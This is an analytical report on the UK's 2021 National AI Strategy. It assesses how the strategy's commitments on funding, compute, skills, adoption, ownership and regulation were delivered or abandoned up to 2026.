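# The UK National AI Strategy of 2021: what it promised, what was delivered, and what it said about AGI risk

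## What the strategy promised and who was to deliver it

The UK National AI Strategy is a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence (AI) that the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence (Office for AI) published on 22 September 2021. The Office for AI, a unit responsible for AI policy across government, was also to oversee the plan's delivery. Nadine Dorries, then Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, signed the foreword jointly with Kwasi Kwarteng, the Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. Dorries presented the strategy to Parliament as Command Paper 525. A command paper is a government document, not a law, so nobody could take the government to court for failing to carry out the strategy.

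The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) defines AI in deliberately loose terms, as "machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence", especially machines that learn from data. It covers subjects ranging from school computing lessons to semiconductor supply chains and international standards. It also has a short passage on the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do.

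### Origins

The strategy had several predecessors. The Industrial Strategy of 2017 aimed to make the UK a global centre for AI innovation, and in the same year the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti reviewed for the government how the AI industry could grow. In April 2018 the government agreed the AI Sector Deal, worth nearly £1 billion, with the country's AI companies and researchers. The deal led to the Office for AI and the AI Council, a committee of independent experts from industry, universities and the public sector that began work in 2019.

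In January 2021 the AI Council published the AI Roadmap, which made 16 recommendations. The central one was that the government should write a national AI strategy. The government did so eight months later, and the council advised on the text and surveyed researchers and companies for evidence. Under the plan, the council was also to hold ministers to the strategy.

### Assumptions, pillars and goals

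The government built the strategy on three assumptions about the coming decade. Each assumption has a matching pillar (the government's word for a group of aims) and, roughly, a matching goal.

| Pillar | Assumption | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in the AI ecosystem | Progress depends on access to people, data, compute (computing power) and finance, and countries compete for all four | Significant growth in the number and type of AI discoveries made and commercialised in the UK |
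| Spreading the benefits to all sectors and regions | AI will become mainstream in much of the economy, and it will take action to ensure that every sector and region benefits | The highest amount of economic and productivity growth due to AI |
| Governing AI effectively | Regulation will need to keep pace with a fast-changing technology | The most trusted and pro-innovation system of AI governance in the world |

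Progress toward the goals is hard to measure. The first has a direction but no number. For the second, it is unclear whether "highest" means higher than other countries or as high as possible, and growth due to AI is difficult to separate from other growth. Measuring the third would require an international ranking of trust in regulators. Officials knew that the effects of AI would be "hard-to-define", and gave this as a reason to publish a set of quantitative indicators later.

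### Whether there was new money

At the launch, ministers cited a figure of £2.3 billion. This money was already committed. The UK government's press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, describes it as investment in AI since 2014. About £1.2 billion of it, roughly half, is itemised, including £250 million for an AI laboratory in the National Health Service, £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles, more than £372 million invested in AI companies through the British Business Bank, and up to £100 million for doctoral training centres.

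Neither the press release nor the strategy's summary of actions includes a new funding figure. Tom Rodden, who presented the strategy for the government, said in his slides that an action plan would follow the Spending Review (the Treasury's multi-year allocation of departmental budgets) and would include "the level of investment in AI".

The UK government's *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022), published on 18 July 2022, still gave £2.3 billion since 2014 as the headline figure. The government had added money piecemeal since the strategy: £117 million for doctoral training centres, £35 million to help businesses use AI, and funding for up to 2,000 more scholarships on master's conversion courses. The plan gave no total for the strategy and no forecast for later years. The strategy set a direction for spending but had no budget of its own, and the £2.3 billion was not a promise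 made in 2021, since that money predated the strategy.

### Which actions can be checked

A two-page summary table lists most of the government's commitments as 39 actions. They are sorted by pillar and deadline, with 10 due within three months, 15 within six, and 14 in the "next 12 months and beyond".

The verb that opens each of the strategy's actions is a quick guide to how firm a commitment it is. Eleven actions begin with "publish" or "launch", so an outsider can later look for the publication or programme. About ten more name some other product or event, such as rolling out new visas or piloting a hub for work on technical standards. The remaining 18 or so begin with verbs like "consider", "support", "explore" and "work with", and have no clear end point. A few cases are arguable, but reclassifying them would not change the pattern much.

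| Deadline | "Publish" or "launch" | Other product or event | Open-ended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 months | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 12 months and beyond | 2 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| All | 11 | 10 | 18 | 39 |

Actions with later deadlines are more often open-ended, which leaves less to check. Three in ten of the actions due in the first three months are open-ended, compared with nine in fourteen in the last group.

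One action in the first column was to launch a consultation on copyright and patents for AI, through the Intellectual Property Office, within three months. This was easy to check, and the action was completed. By July 2022 the office had consulted and published the government's response, which proposed changing copyright law so that developers could more easily analyse protected material for machine learning. But the government had committed only to consult, so the action would have been just as complete if ministers had then left the law unchanged. Another checkable action, the white paper on AI regulation, was due in early 2022 but came out in March 2023.

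One open-ended commitment, in the longest time bracket, was for the government to "consider what open and machine-readable government datasets can be published for AI models". The table lists no responsible department, number of datasets or final date for this, and a single meeting would be enough to fulfil it. The Action Plan of 2022 has no entry on the subject, but that does not prove failure, because officials may have considered the matter and decided against publishing anything. If the wording had been "publish a list of datasets by September 2022", the same omission would have counted as a missed deadline.

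The test measures accountability and is a poor guide to importance. One of the open-ended actions was to "back diversity in AI" by continuing existing support for doctoral and master's students, and ten months later the UK government could report actual places and funding. By contrast, ministers were to "determine" within three months what role data protection law should play in governing AI, but in July 2022 they were "now considering" how the two fitted together.

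### The first-year problem

Critics at the launch objected that most of the detail in the ten-year plan covered only its first year. The table supports their objection: 25 of the 39 actions were due within six months, and it gives no separate dates for the period from late 2022 to 2031.

The government answered in the strategy's closing pages that strategies are "a response to the moment in which they exist" and that further actions would have to follow as the technology changed. Rodden also wrote in his slides that the plan "can and will adapt". This defence is partly fair. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months after the strategy came out, and a detailed programme for 2024 written in 2021 would have aged badly. But the defence holds only if someone adapts the plan on a regular timetable and in public. The government had promised four things for this purpose: an implementation plan, progress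 indicators, the Office for AI to run the strategy, and the AI Council to oversee it.

### What became of the delivery machinery

The strategy promised "detailed and measurable plans" for its first stage before the end of 2021. The Action Plan that ministers published in July 2022, some seven months late, was mostly a list of things that departments had done since the launch. It is organised by the three pillars rather than the 39 actions, and some of its items, such as an update to a crop map of England, have no obvious counterpart in the strategy. Tom Whittaker, in *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, an analysis for the law firm Burges Salmon, wrote that it was "not straightforward" to match the outcomes to the original actions, though he also thought that much of the activity had led to tangible results. The government undertook to update the Action Plan every year, but no second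 edition seems to have appeared. The last addition to the strategy's web page, in December 2022, was an infographic of the year's achievements.

The government promised to publish **indicators** at regular intervals, so that the public could see progress and the government could correct its course. In the Action Plan, ministers were still "committed to developing appropriate metrics" and were gathering baseline data on the size of the AI sector. There is no sign that they ever published the promised set. This is probably the most serious of the four gaps, because the goals themselves contain little that can be measured.

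The Office for AI began by setting up a cross-government AI Strategy Delivery Group. According to *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) by the National Audit Office, the independent body that examines public spending for Parliament, the group lasted until March 2022, six months after the strategy was published and four months before the Action Plan. In February 2023 Rishi Sunak, by then prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over AI policy from the two departments whose ministers had signed the strategy. DSIT set up a new board of directors to oversee delivery in October 2023, nineteen months after the first group ended. By April 2024 the office was no longer a separate body, and the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page now lists it as part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate.

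The National Audit Office examined the strategy's aim that the public sector should set an example in the safe and ethical use of AI. It found that the work was spread over many bodies, without clear accountabilities, an implementation plan or performance metrics, although the government had promised a plan and metrics for the strategy as a whole. This finding covers only one aim and does not show that the other parts of the strategy were equally badly run. In the office's survey of 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, 21% had their own AI strategy and 37% had put AI to use, typically in one or two applications each.

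**The AI Council.** In 2021 the government said that it would "renew and strengthen" the council. The UK government's *AI Council* page records that the council last met on 21 June 2023. Two weeks later, DSIT said in the UK government's *AI Council* (2023) announcement that the members' terms, of up to three years, were ending and that a wider group of expert advisers would take over, advising on AI and other subjects. In October, Paul Scully, a minister in the department, similarly told Parliament that it wanted more diverse advice (Parallel Parliament, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023). The expiring terms do not explain why the government appointed no new members, and advisers consulted individually are less able to hold a department to account than a standing council.

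Wendy Hall, who had sat on the council, described the effect to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). "I could not tell you whether there is a functioning AI strategy," she said. "There is a strategy on the Web." She thought the 2021 aims were still sound, but said the government had shifted its attention to the safety of the most capable models and to the international summit planned for that autumn, while skills and adoption slipped. She wanted a council reinstated to "hold the Government's feet to the fire".

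Hall was a former member who no longer received briefings, so her uncertainty partly reflects her distance from government. She added that not everything had stopped, and said that public funding of research and doctoral training continued the strategy. Jeremy Silver, the head of Digital Catapult, a publicly funded innovation centre, told the same session that the approach had become "somewhat fragmented" and that the summit had drawn officials away from other work with his organisation. Together with the auditors' findings, this evidence suggests that programmes continued but the government lost the means of steering them as one strategy.

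### The move to the Cabinet Office

Responsibility moved again in the summer of 2026. On 22 July Andy Burnham's government announced that it would break up DSIT and share its functions among other departments. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Ministers created an AI Taskforce within a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It is a different body from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which worked on the safety of advanced models.

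The new taskforce has a much stronger position than the Office for AI had. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes its "fundamental purpose" as directing and implementing the government's AI strategy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. He was chief scientific adviser in 2021 and welcomed the National AI Strategy in the launch press release. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott would be the official in charge, at director general level, one of the most senior civil service grades.

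### Whether the strategy is still in force

The strategy that the taskforce is to implement is no longer, in practice, the one from 2021, but the government does not appear to have withdrawn the older document. In March 2026 the web page for the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was still online, with no notice of withdrawal and no change since December 2022. This is unlikely to reflect a general habit of leaving old papers alone, since officials did withdraw a related one. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019), a progress report on the 2018 deal, is stamped "withdrawn" with the date 23 June 2025.

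Ministers replaced the strategy without cancelling it. In the summer of 2024, a member of Parliament asked the new Labour government whether it would publish an AI strategy. The reply, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, did not mention that one already existed and pointed to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was then in preparation and came out in January 2025. The OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, describes the plan as the UK's "central AI strategy document". In May 2026, an opposition member challenged the government's direction on AI. The minister, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*, answered that there was "a very clear strategy", meaning the 2025 plan, and that 75% of it was already complete. A public dashboard tracks the plan's progress.

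## Compute, skills and adoption: promises against results

The 2025 plan returned to three problems that officials had described in 2021: Britain had too little computing power, too few people with AI skills, and too few organisations using the technology. The 2021 strategy described each problem frankly but made more cautious promises, especially on compute.

### Compute: a promise to write a report

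In 2021 the UK government conceded that British computing infrastructure seemed to lag behind that of the US, China, Japan and Germany. It also saw a growing gap between the computing power available to large companies and to academic researchers. It promised to study how much compute the country needed for AI, but did not promise to build a new machine. The Office for AI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, were to carry out the study and publish the result within six months, by about March 2022.

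The web page for the UK government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) dates from June 2022, after the deadline had passed. The final report came out on 6 March 2023, about a year late. It is debatable whether this was the promised study. An independent panel wrote it, and it covered all kinds of advanced computing. The panel built on an earlier analysis by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and the consultancy Technopolis. That analysis examined what AI research needed, which was closer to the original promise.

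The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) reported that in November 2022 the UK had 1.3% of the world's compute capacity and none of the 25 most powerful machines. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, chaired the five-member panel. For AI, a more informative measure is the number of accelerators, the specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which developers train models. British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100s, a leading chip at the time.

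| Who had the chips | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| UK researchers, public systems (2023) | Fewer than 1,000 A100s |
| Perlmutter, a US public supercomputer | 6,000 A100s |
| OpenAI, on Microsoft's cloud (2020) | 10,000 GPUs |
| Leonardo, an EU public supercomputer | 14,000 A100s |
| Meta (2022) | 21,400 A100s |

Meta alone had more than twenty times as many GPUs as all British public researchers together, and used them only for AI, whereas the public machines also serve other sciences. In 2020, researchers from Imperial College London and DeepMind, Google's London AI company, used neural networks to approximate the equation that governs how molecules behave. They needed 850,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and got them on a German supercomputer, because no British public machine was large enough and commercial cloud services cost too much.

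Two of the panel's ten recommendations were for new hardware. The panel wanted the government to set up an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top accelerators by summer 2023. It also recommended building an exascale computer, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second, in two phases ending in 2026. At the time, the exascale machine had no funding. *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*, an article by the technology trade association techUK, reports that the government committed £900 million to exascale and AI compute alongside the review.

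### What the government built

The AI Research Resource exists, and is the clearest result in this part of the strategy. Its first stage, which cost £250 million, comprises two supercomputers: Isambard-AI at Bristol University and the smaller Dawn at Cambridge. Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, two years after the panel's target date. According to an official infographic of January 2026, it helped to raise the country's AI compute from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. These figures count the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI, while "exascale" normally refers to the high-precision arithmetic of scientific simulation. Britain can therefore have 21 exaflops for AI and still lack an exascale computer.)

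The compute review lists Leonardo, which has 14,000 A100s, at 10 exaflops of AI performance. At that rate, Britain's 21 exaflops of public capacity in 2025 was roughly equivalent to 29,000 A100s, somewhat more than Meta used in 2022. The real equivalent may be only half as many, because manufacturers quote higher speeds for less precise arithmetic and the two totals may not use the same precision. Either way, Britain had roughly the capacity that one company had three years earlier, and the largest companies have expanded a great deal since.

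Researchers have made good use of the machines. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. People at 43 British universities ran 414 projects, and about two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. The second finding is less firm than the project count because it relies on users' own judgments in a study the government paid for. The evaluators called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of public infrastructure. They found that capacity met demand during the period they examined, but saw signs that it was beginning to fall short. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

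The Conservative government chose Edinburgh for the exascale computer, but the new Labour government cancelled it in 2024. Salmon notes that the two parties argued at length over whether anyone had ever allocated the money. In 2025 ministers restored the project as the "next national supercomputer", with £750 million. *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026) describes a £1.1 billion hardware plan of June 2026 that includes a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. This is probably the same machine, since the place and the sum match.

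Builders completed the frame of the supercomputer's building in September 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the last beam, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) by EPCC, the national supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh. In its autumn newsletter, EPCC (2026) wrote that it was still choosing a supplier and expected service to begin in the first quarter of 2028, about two years after the date the panel had set. Full details of the system will be known only after the procurement.

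### The target for 2030

The AI Opportunities Action Plan set a numerical target, which the 2021 strategy did not. OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in its policy database, records a £1 billion commitment to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030. In the government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), the prime minister cites a figure of £2 billion for expanding UK compute as a whole. The larger sum probably includes funding for Edinburgh.

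The infographic puts the 2030 target at 420 exaflops, twenty times the 2025 level of 21, so Isambard-AI is part of the baseline and cannot also count as progress towards the target. Yet the progress report presents its opening as a sign that the government is "already making good" on the twentyfold promise. On the infographic's figures, the expansion had barely begun by January 2026.

The next steps were a sixfold increase in supercomputer capacity at Cambridge, due by spring 2026, and up to £250 million for cloud capacity. New hardware might well be ranked separately from Dawn, so Dawn's fall in the rankings does not show that the Cambridge upgrade is late.

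Even twentyfold growth may not keep up with demand. Salmon also reports a forecast by Technopolis, again for the government, that British demand for AI compute will rise about thirtyfold, from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. These totals are hard to accept, because Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet 15% of current demand for advanced compute. If that share applied here, it would be at least 5 billion GPU-hours a year, but 29,000 chips running day and night provide only about a quarter of a billion. The forecast also relies on a survey in which users of national facilities were probably over-represented. The growth rate may be more reliable than the totals. If it is right, public machines will meet a shrinking share of demand even if the government hits its target.

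### Skills: build, use, inspire

The government divided its skills policy into three parts, each for a different audience. "Build" was for people who develop AI, such as researchers and engineers. "Use" was for employees who work with AI in fields like advertising or human resources, and for their employers. "Inspire" was for everyone else, especially schoolchildren.

Officials had better evidence on skills than on compute. Online vacancies for AI and data science had grown by 16% in a year, to more than 110,000 in 2020. A separate finding was that 69% of vacancies were hard to fill. About half of surveyed firms said applicants' lack of AI skills had affected their business. In another survey, by the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute, only 18% of respondents thought enough training was available to the existing workforce.

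For people who build AI, the UK government mainly promised to continue existing programmes. It was funding 16 doctoral training centres to produce 1,000 PhDs over five years. It was also funding 2,500 places on master's conversion courses, which retrain graduates of other subjects, with up to 1,000 scholarships for under-represented groups. In their first year these courses enrolled over 1,200 students, more than 40% of them women and a quarter of them Black. By contrast, 53% of firms in the industry had no women in AI jobs. But those students enrolled before the strategy was published, so the strategy deserves credit only for continuing the scheme. Ministers did continue it, and by July 2022 they had announced more money for doctoral centres and scholarships.

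The government's promises for the other two groups were less definite. For users, it said it would publish research on the skills businesses needed and teach AI and data science through Skills Bootcamps, which are free courses of up to 16 weeks for adults. For the "inspire" group, it said it would support the National Centre for Computing Education and improve careers advice.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved from specialists to the general workforce. The progress report counts over 1 million free AI courses, which technology companies deliver with the government, and sets a goal of 10 million workers with AI skills by 2030. Because one worker may take several courses, the government has reached at most about a tenth of its goal, and perhaps noticeably less. Completing a course is also weak evidence of acquiring a skill, particularly if the course is short.

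Specialist training has continued under new names. TechFirst, a £187 million programme, includes undergraduate scholarships for up to 350 students in the first intake and later for up to 900 a year. The Spärck scholarships pay tuition and living costs for hundreds of master's students at nine universities. According to the infographic, 200,000 people are studying on AI-related programmes in higher education, a category far too broad to compare with the 2,500 conversion places of 2021. These figures count places, courses or pounds, and none of them shows whether employers now find it easier to fill vacancies, which was the problem the government had described.

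**Visas** were the part of the skills policy with the most specific design. The strategy listed these changes, most of which the government had announced two months earlier in its Innovation Strategy:

- a High Potential Individual route for graduates of top universities abroad, with no job offer required
- a scale-up route for skilled people with an offer from a fast-growing company
- an easier Innovator route for entrepreneurs, without the old requirement of £50,000 in investment
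- a Global Business Mobility visa for overseas companies moving staff to Britain

The visa policy has lasted through a change of government. In January 2026 Labour ministers reported that they were expanding the High Potential Individual route, the Global Talent route for established or promising leaders in a field, and Innovator Founder, the successor to Innovator. They were also doubling the resources of a taskforce that recruits abroad, and planned to refund visa fees for some AI researchers. The refunds suggest that cost was still putting people off after the routes opened. The announcements do not say how many AI specialists came because of the new routes.

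### Adoption: what the 27% measured

The strategy's baseline for adoption came from a survey by the consultancy EY for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In the survey, 27% of organisations had implemented AI in their business processes, 38% were planning or piloting it, and 33% had no plans to adopt it. Large organisations were far more likely to have adopted it.

Later figures are difficult to compare with this one. The National Audit Office (NAO) found that 37% of government bodies had put AI to use in autumn 2023, which is ten percentage points above EY's figure but does not show an increase in adoption. EY surveyed companies and charities, while the NAO surveyed public bodies, many of them large. The NAO survey also came two years later, after ChatGPT had changed what many people meant by "using AI".

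The mix of large and small organisations in a sample can alone produce a gap that wide. Suppose 60% of large organisations and 15% of small ones use AI. A sample that is half large organisations gives an adoption rate of about 38%, and one that is a tenth large gives about 20%. Definitions matter just as much. If EY had counted pilots and plans as adoption, its headline figure would have been 65%. A firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters might answer yes to one survey and no to another about business processes. Showing whether policy had sped up adoption would require putting the same question to the same kind of sample every year.

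The UK government promised research into why organisations adopt AI, and a programme with UKRI for sectors where AI had high potential but was little used. BridgeAI, run by the public innovation agency Innovate UK, fits the description of that programme. It offers businesses advice, funding and expertise, and in late 2025 ministers announced that they would expand it to help thousands more by the end of the Parliament. They now say they want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, which would be measurable if all seven used a common survey.

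The progress report gives some direct counts of AI use in public services. It says that AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, or 2.4 million scans, which is adoption on a national scale. It also says that 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities use an AI tool to write up meetings, though this is still closer to a trial.

None of this shows that Britain has gained the economic growth that was the strategy's second goal. *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the UK government's prospectus for a research body that the Treasury and DSIT set up in June 2026, states that evidence of AI's effects on the productivity of firms or the whole economy "remains limited". Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, is unconvinced by the government's accounts of progress and, in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, calls the response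 to the plan's first anniversary a "predictable flurry of reassurance".

### Who owns British AI

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, made a broader criticism in an essay written around January 2024. It argued that Britain had paid for research and encouraged adoption, while the companies and infrastructure in between went to foreign owners. It also argued that British governments judged success by narrow measures, such as the number of start-ups and academic citations, and never explained what a domestic AI industry was supposed to do for the economy.

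Much of the argument relies on the example of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Without DeepMind, Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers would fall from 7.2% to 1.9%. The company gave access to compute as one reason for selling, so on this account Britain also loses firms when it underinvests in infrastructure. A lack of domestic finance makes such losses more likely, because young companies turn to American venture capital.

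The citation figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding the largest contributor would shrink almost any medium-sized country's share, and a hundred papers is a small sample. DeepMind's researchers also still work mainly in London, regardless of who owns the company. The point about compute is stronger, since the government's own reviewers found the same shortage.

Ministers knew in 2021 that companies struggled to grow and stay British-owned. The strategy quotes the AI Council's warning about this and promises a report on funding by autumn 2022. It also presents DeepMind's success in predicting protein shapes as an example of what Britain can do, without mentioning its owner, Google.

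Labour's reply relies on public compute, AI Growth Zones and a state investment fund. The five Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, north-east England and Lanarkshire, are areas where the government speeds up planning permission and power connections for data centres. The progress report credits them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but it also lists moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do, so much of this must still be to come. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) said the money seemed to have arrived but questioned whether the infrastructure could keep up.

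The zones also affect where data centres are built more than who owns them. The largest private commitments Blackman reports alongside the June hardware plan were worth nearly £4 billion and came from AMD, an American chipmaker, and Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam. Foreign-owned data centres still bring jobs and fast connections and are subject to British law, but they give Britain little control over the supply of chips or the profits.

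The UK Sovereign AI Fund, which the government launched in April 2026 with £500 million, addresses ownership more directly. It offers British start-ups investments of £1 million to £10 million and up to 1 million GPU-hours on public machines. That is slightly more computing time than the Imperial and DeepMind chemistry project received in Germany, though today's chips do more in an hour. Meta's 2022 chips could have supplied 1 million GPU-hours in two days. In November the fund invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips, and then in Agon, a defence company (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026; Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, 2026).

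Many in the industry think the sums are too small. Some venture capitalists called the fund a drop in the ocean and said expensive electricity and slow grid connections were greater obstacles. Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, reports an open letter from executives, whose companies might benefit from the money, asking for forty times as much and warning that the country is losing resilience and influence. In January, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had said of data centres that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" (quoted in The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*). Her aim was much more modest than the 2021 ambition to be a "global AI superpower", and probably more realistic.

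Small stakes cannot keep a company British. When the fund invested in CuspAI, a Cambridge company that designs materials, in July 2026, the press reported a valuation of £2 billion, at which £10 million would buy 0.5% of the company. Another of the fund's investments, Isomorphic Labs, began as part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Ministers have a stronger tool in the National Security and Investment Act, which lets them examine and block takeovers on security grounds. One of the strategy's actions was to "monitor and use" the Act while keeping the country open for business.

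## Regulation: from a promised white paper to the dispute over a law

In 2021 ministers promised a white paper, a document that sets out proposed policy, in which they would decide how Britain should regulate AI. The Office for AI was to publish it in early 2022. Until then ministers kept sector-led regulation, under which existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, oversees banks that use AI, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices that contain it. Some regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (personal data) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (discrimination), cover one subject across every sector.

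The policy went back to 2018, when the government agreed with the House of Lords that a blanket law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage. In 2021 the UK government gave four reasons for it:

- The harms are often old problems or extensions of them, and the part of a system that counts as AI keeps changing.
- Uses of AI are complicated, so even under a general law somebody would have to settle the detail use by use.
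- Regulators were already responding, and could act sooner than the government could agree on a regime for every sector.
- AI arrives together with other changes, such as mobile working and the dominance of large online platforms, and a regulator that examines a whole use can deal with them together.

Officials acknowledged the drawbacks. Regulators might make contradictory demands, which would discourage companies from using one system in several sectors. Their remits overlap, so responsibility can be unclear, and some issues may fall outside every remit. Policy built on an existing law such as data protection could also be too narrow, since many AI systems use no personal data. International bodies were drafting rules too, and could overtake a national effort. The European Union had proposed its AI Act five months earlier.

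The white paper was to weigh three main options. The government could remove existing rules that held back innovation without good reason, keep the sector-based approach and let regulators work flexibly, or add principles or rules specific to AI that would apply in every sector.

### One model, several regulators

The case for sector-led regulation is strongest for a system with one purpose, such as software that reads X-rays. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, which one company trains and many others use for different tasks. Suppose an American developer supplies the same model to a British bank for assessing loan applications, a recruitment agency for ranking CVs and a hospital for summarising patients' notes. An update then makes the model less accurate about people with certain foreign names.

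The government's reasons hold up well so far. The bank's problem is unfair lending, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) knows far more about than a new AI regulator would. The FCA could also act against the bank without waiting for anyone to define AI.

But the developer's update caused all three failures. The financial regulator has no authority over the agency or the hospital and might never hear of their problems. The data protection and equality regulators could investigate all three organisations, but only within their own subjects, so they would have had little to investigate if the update had instead made the model worse at arithmetic. No regulator has a general power to make the developer test the update, report the fault or withdraw the model. Each can only put pressure on the organisations it oversees, which did not cause the fault and cannot repair it.

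Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found a similar pattern in practice. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The committee considered large developers far too free to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, since those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. Witnesses described AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The inquiry was about threats to human rights, so it is better evidence that gaps exist than of how often existing regulators cope.

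### The white paper

In July 2022, with the white paper already late, the government published a shorter policy paper. Ministers proposed six principles that every regulator would apply in its own way, without any new law at first. Regulators would identify AI by its ability to learn from data and to act with some independence from human control, rather than by a fixed definition. This was a reasonable answer to the worry that what counts as AI keeps changing.

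OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later. The white paper followed in March 2023 and cut the six principles to five, mainly by merging safety with security. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* lists the five. They would apply to the bank in the example roughly as follows.

| Principle | For a bank that uses AI to assess loans |
|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Check that the system works reliably and resists tampering |
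| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Tell applicants about the AI and be able to explain a refusal |
| Fairness | Avoid unlawful discrimination between applicants |
| Accountability and governance | Make named people responsible for the system |
| Contestability and redress | Give applicants a way to challenge a refusal |

The principles had no statutory force. Ministers argued that new legal duties could burden companies and slow innovation, and they wanted to be able to adjust the principles as the technology changed. They expected to introduce a legal duty later for regulators to take the principles into account, but never did.

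The government had therefore kept the sector-based approach and added principles without rules, the mildest version of the cross-sector option. The principles gave regulators a common vocabulary, which might make their demands more consistent, but did little about the gaps, because a principle without legal force cannot extend a regulator's powers. Equality, data protection and financial law already required the bank to do much of what the table lists, and the arrangement still did not cover the developer. The white paper discussed general-purpose models, but ministers judged it too early for rules aimed at them.

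They also promised central functions, meaning government staff who would monitor risks across sectors, look for gaps and help regulators work together. These were the main remedy for the overlaps that officials had admitted in 2021, but nearly a year later they were still hard to find. A House of Lords (2024) report on large language models has a chapter on making the white paper work, with headings that include "Where are the central functions?" and "Do the regulators have what it takes?"

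### The response of February 2024

The government answered the consultation on its white paper in February 2024. It kept the five principles and the existing regulators, asked 14 of those regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, and provided £10 million to improve their expertise.

The Commons science committee thought the funding was far too small. It calculated that an equal share for each regulator would be about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. That share is roughly £714,000, enough to pay a small team of specialists for a few years. The comparison with Microsoft is a little exaggerated, since a regulator does not need to match the revenue of the companies it oversees. The committee's more serious objection was that many of these regulators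 already lacked the resources for their existing work.

More importantly, ministers now accepted in the response that the most capable general-purpose models cut across regulators' remits. They also accepted that every country would eventually need legislation once it understood the risks better, but gave no date. This came close to admitting that the sector-led approach could not deal with the American developer in the example.

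In May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* supported keeping sectoral regulation but called on the next government to decide quickly whether Britain also needed a law on AI. The committee also asked ministers to name any developer that had refused to let the government test its models before release, which implies that officials could not compel access.

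### Labour's missing bill

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Once in office, ministers said in the King's Speech that they would seek to establish suitable legislation, but their programme included no AI bill. According to the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would work to make companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. One was to restrict development if the risks became unacceptable.

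One difficulty was who would enforce such a law. ControlAI wants to turn the AI Security Institute (AISI) into an independent regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious. It says that a regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, may eventually be needed, but that safety standards and the science of the risks are still immature. It suggests that ministers could hold interim powers while a later bill is prepared, and calls for a clear timetable in any case.

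Keir Starmer's government never produced the bill or the timetable. On 4 June 2026, weeks before Andy Burnham took over as prime minister, the Labour peer Wendy Alexander told the Lords that cross-sector regulation would come and that the only question was when. She attributed the delay to a fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

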